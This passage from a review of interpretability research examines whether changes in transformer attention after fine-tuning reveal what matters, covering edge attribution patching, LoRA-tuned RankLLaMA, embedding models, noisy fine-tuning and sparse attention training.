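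They measured importance with edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat a transformer as a network of heads and MLPs joined by edges, each of which carries one component's output to a later component. To test an edge by activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a normal prompt but replaces the signal on that edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the answer. The edge matters if this shrinks the right answer's lead over the wrong ones.

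This takes a separate run for every edge, which is too slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effect instead:

ΔL ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the signal on the edge, L is the right answer's lead, and the gradient is computed on the normal prompt. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 2 on the normal prompt and 5 on the corrupted one. If the gradient is −0.4, the estimated effect is (5 − 2) × (−0.4) = −1.2. Estimating the effect of every edge in the model takes only one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

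The estimate, like Jain and colleagues' search for a weight to delete, assumes that the lead changes linearly with the signal. When Syed and colleagues checked it on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the estimates agreed only weakly with real patching (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. Even so, on two of three tasks the method recovered previously identified circuits better than a slower automated method. It is therefore more trustworthy for choosing a set of important edges than for measuring the effect of a single edge. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a later version that integrates gradients to make the circuits more faithful.

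### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Li and colleagues made corrupted prompts by masking the words that mattered. In the review "a sometimes tedious film", for example, they masked "tedious". For question answering they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation the entire English sentence. They then ranked the edges of each fine-tuned model and kept the top 400. With every other edge set to zero, the models retained at least 90% of their performance.

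Because the ranking relies on an approximation, they also checked it with real activation patching. Corrupting the top 400 edges reduced performance by 79% to 86%, depending on the model and task, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges, averaged over 20 draws.

Llama-2-7B has more than half a million edges, because each of its 1,024 heads can read from every component in earlier layers. Corrupting 400 random edges still reduced its performance by 52% to 58%, a surprisingly large drop. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the top 400 edges are nearly sufficient on their own, since a random sample would contain almost none of them. Corrupted signals may push later layers toward wrong outputs in a way that zeros do not. The ranking is better than chance, but the gap between top-ranked and random edges is smaller than one would expect if only a few hundred edges mattered.

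The layers whose attention changed most were mostly not the layers with the most important edges. Many layers contributed almost nothing to the 400 most important edges, while the attention changes were spread more evenly. Li and colleagues measured this spread with an entropy score that is 1 if all layers contribute equally and 0 if a single layer contributes everything. Edge importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, and attention change scored substantially higher. They conclude that the amount of change is "only weakly correlated with causal relevance".

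This is good evidence against judging a layer's importance by how much its maps changed. It is weaker evidence about individual heads, because a layer's importance score also includes its MLP, which has no attention map and could make the score high on its own. Averaging KL over all the heads in a layer can also hide a large change in one important head. A more direct test would compare each head's change with that head's importance.

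The result also doesn't show that the attention changes were useless. Edge attribution patching measures how much the finished model relies on an edge, and the model may have relied on it just as much before fine-tuning. For example, Prakash and colleagues' object-tracking models kept most of their original circuit. Putting the old attention maps back into the fine-tuned model would test whether the changes mattered.

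A recognisable attention pattern was no better as a guide to importance. Li and colleagues looked for induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token after it. They measured the overlap between these heads and the important ones as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. The largest overlap was 16.7%, in GPT-2 Small on one of the question-answering datasets. With 24 induction heads and 109 important heads, that means 19 heads were in both groups. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so chance alone would give about 18.

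The important components were more useful for predicting what fine-tuning would damage. Training a model on one task usually made it worse at a very different one, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important components. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components during training, performance on the other task improved in all nine combinations they tested, by 2% to 84%. However, freezing any large part of a model limits forgetting, so the experiment needs a control that freezes the same number of unrelated components.

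### Measuring attention to defined features

Perlman and colleagues, who studied a model that ranks search results, measured attention to defined categories of token pairs instead of overall change.

Their model, RankLLaMA-7B, is a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. As *LoRA* (2021) describes, the method freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In place of a full update to a weight matrix W, the model learns two thin matrices whose product it adds to W:

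W_new = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. In RankLLaMA, a typical attention matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they have about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many. Keeping the original weights also helps with interpretability, because researchers can remove the update from one head or layer and leave it in place everywhere else.

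In RankLLaMA's input, the query comes before the passage. Because the model has a causal mask, passage tokens can attend to the query but not the reverse. The table shows how three features' shares of attention changed, excluding attention to the first token. Layers are numbered from 1 to 32.

| Feature | Change in attention | Correlation when keeping updates | Correlation when omitting updates |
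|---|---|---|---|
| Document tokens attending to the query | rose in layers 8 to 22 | 0.71 | −0.68 |
| Attention to rare words | rose in layers 8 to 19, fell from layer 20 | 0.92 | −0.89 |
| Attention between matching words | mostly fell from layer 11, rose in the last layer | 0.37 | −0.63 |

The correlations come from a second experiment, which tested where the attention updates matter for ranking. Perlman and colleagues kept the LoRA updates to attention in only six consecutive layers, or removed them from only those six, and repeated this across the network. They kept the MLP updates throughout. A positive correlation in the third column means keeping the updates helped ranking more in layers where attention to the feature had risen more. A negative correlation in the last column means removing the updates from such layers hurt ranking more.

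Both tests point to the middle of the network, roughly layers 10 to 18. Fine-tuning raised the ranking score from 0.199 to 0.911 out of 1. Keeping the attention updates only in a window within this region raised it by more than 0.4 over the original model. But part of that gain may come from the MLP updates, which the original model doesn't have. Keeping the attention updates in a single layer gave nearly the same gain at almost every layer, as expected if the MLPs supplied much of it. Removing attention updates avoids this problem because both models being compared have the MLP updates. The largest loss came from removing the attention updates in layers 13 to 18.

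The high correlations also call for some caution. Neighbouring windows share five of their six layers, and 32 layers have room for only five windows that don't overlap. Two curves that both peak in the middle of the network will therefore correlate strongly even if neither causes the other. With windows of three or four layers, the correlations for rare words drop to about 0.8. Perlman and colleagues describe their account as correlational.

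The fall in attention between matching words is surprising, because matching the query's words to a passage should help a search engine rank it. The definition may be too broad, since it counts any two identical words, including a token and itself. A narrower feature, document tokens attending to matching words in the query, correlated at 0.92 with the gain from keeping updates. Fine-tuning may have reduced attention between matching words overall while making more use of the matches that help with ranking. If so, the broad category combines useful and useless attention, even though it seems sensible.

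Differences in measurement may explain why Perlman and colleagues' correlations seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that change and importance are only weakly related. Li and colleagues counted every movement of attention, whereas Perlman and colleagues counted only attention to features chosen for their relevance to ranking. The studies also measured importance differently. Removing a LoRA update tests whether a layer's fine-tuning matters, while edge attribution patching tests whether the finished model relies on that layer. Changes in attention may be a useful guide when researchers already know which features the model should attend to and test the updates directly.

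The ranking result comes from 50 queries, each with one relevant passage and 99 random ones, which are easier to reject than passages on a similar topic. A version of the model trained on longer documents showed a similar pattern, with the important updates in about layers 7 to 16.

### From the prompt to the content words

*From Building Blocks to Planning* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on spatial tasks in which text characters represent a map. Attention changed most in the middle layers, and the fine-tuned model attended more to informative symbols such as # and *. The middle layers also mattered most in RankLLaMA, but BERT changed most in its last layers, so fine-tuning does not seem to change attention most in the same layers of every language model.

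In *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings*, Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to make Llama-3.2-1B produce better text embeddings, and followed its attention at several points during training. A text embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a whole text. The model learned to give similar vectors to a sentence and a reworded version of it. The embedding was the vector at the last token, so that token had to collect the sentence's meaning.

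In one experiment, a prompt asked which cluster the sentence "a man is driving a car" belonged to, and the maps showed the last token's attention in the last layer. At every stage, the token attended mostly to itself. Before fine-tuning, much of the remaining attention went to prompt words outside that sentence. After about 100 steps, it had moved to "man", "driving" and "car". With much longer training, attention spread out more evenly and performance fell. This over-trained stage is at 2,500 steps in the main text but 20,000 in the figure caption.

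The shift is consistent with the improvement in the embeddings. The best fine-tuned version scored 53.9% on a set of clustering tasks, compared with 46.8% for the original model with the same prompt. But the shift doesn't show that attention to the content words caused the improvement, because the last token has already gathered information from the sentence in every layer before the last. The plot also averages over the layer's heads, so it can't show whether all of them shifted a little or a few shifted a lot.

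Roth and colleagues checked the pattern on other sentences but did not report intervening on the attention. One could block the last token's attention to the three content words in the last layer and measure how much the embedding's quality falls. If it fell much more in the fine-tuned model than in the original, the shift in attention would probably contribute to the improvement. The same test on the over-trained model could show whether the evenly spread attention causes its poor performance or only accompanies it.

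### Small changes in attention, large changes in accuracy

The reference can also be a fine-tuned model rather than the original one. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on corrupted data with models fine-tuned on clean data. This removes the changes that any fine-tuning on the task would produce and leaves those due to the corruption. The paper used GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on the same three kinds of task as Li and colleagues. The corrupted data had typing errors, grammatical errors or wrong answers in 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples.

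Wrong answers generally did the most harm and usually changed attention the most, but the changes in attention were very small in every case. The heads' ranking of the most attended tokens also stayed much the same. Even so, with 40% wrong labels, Qwen2's accuracy at judging sentiment dropped from 94.4% to 57.7%, not far above chance.

A model can therefore attend to nearly the same positions and still give much worse answers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* concludes that noise mainly affects the MLPs, but its measurements don't establish this. Changes to a head's value and output weights don't show in its attention map either. The comparison of whole internal vectors showed large differences, but these vectors combine the outputs of heads and MLPs, so the differences could come from either.

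A "very small" change is also hard to judge without a baseline from clean models with different seeds. The researchers reported such a baseline for the internal vectors but not for attention. Clean models with different seeds had vector similarity scores of at least 0.89, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 under noise, so the noise clearly changed the vectors. Three further runs of Llama-2-7B with 40% wrong labels and different seeds scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% at judging sentiment, so attention maps from one run may not represent the others.

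### Can training make an ordinary map easier to read?

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained ordinary language models to have maps in which most cells are empty, as they are in a compiled model's. They gave each pair of positions a gate that is either open or closed:

output = (G ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k)) V

G is a grid of ones and zeros, and ⊙ means multiplying the two grids cell by cell. The model opens each gate at random, with a higher probability when the query and key match more closely. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss close to a target. It puts more weight on prediction when the loss is above the target and more on closing gates when the loss is below it.

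| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Connections left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The losses rose slightly and OLMo-7B performed about as well as before on a range of benchmarks, but the number of connections fell sharply. GPT-2 processed 64 tokens at a time, so 0.22% leaves an average of fewer than ten connections per head, and a typical head reads nothing for most of the 64 positions.

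In Draye and colleagues' models, the gates come after the softmax, so the weights in a row no longer have to sum to 1 and a head doesn't need a token like BOS to absorb spare attention. A row can therefore be empty, as it can in a RASP selector.

The sparse models were also easier to analyze. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 heads in the original. In most of the 9, each position attended to one earlier position a fixed distance away. Across several tasks, explaining the same share of a model's behaviour took between 5 and 97 times fewer connections in the sparse models, but only between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer heads. When the researchers chose one set of heads for a whole task instead of for each prompt, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original on one task, possibly because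 it used different circuits for different prompts.

The clearest maps come from a small sparse model that adds two-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer attends to the two digits it depends on, and a later layer attends to the carry only when there is one. An ordinary model also adds correctly, but its maps are scattered. The researchers trained the sparse model with a penalty on connections from the start, so its maps don't show that sparse training reveals the method an existing model already used.

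In the language models too, the sparse map describes the model produced by the extra training. That training ran for 400,000 steps in OLMo-7B and 1.2 million in GPT-2, long enough for the models to change how they do a task. Weiss and colleagues had already shown that transformers can learn a programmed attention pattern that ordinary training doesn't produce. A sparse map may therefore show a simpler method learned during the extra training, rather than a simplified picture of the original method.

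Closed gates can also hide a token's influence. The softmax still includes every token, so a token behind a closed gate can take weight from the tokens behind open ones. If one token has a raw score of 3 and another has −3, their gates open about 95% and 5% of the time. But the softmax divides the scores by √d_k, which is 8 in GPT-2, so the second token still gets about 47% as much weight as the first. In the compiled counter, the a's affect the count only by taking weight from BOS. A sparse model could therefore count a's while showing a connection to BOS and almost none to the a's.

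The most promising way to compare maps before and after fine-tuning would be to make the model sparse first, then fine-tune it on a new task with the gates still in place. Draye and colleagues leave this kind of fine-tuning to future work. After it, researchers could list the connections that opened or closed, instead of comparing thousands of small weights. The list would be much easier to read than an ordinary pair of maps, and short enough to test each connection by closing its gate. The sparse model's connections would be as clear as a compiled model's, but researchers would have no specification telling them in advance which ones should change.
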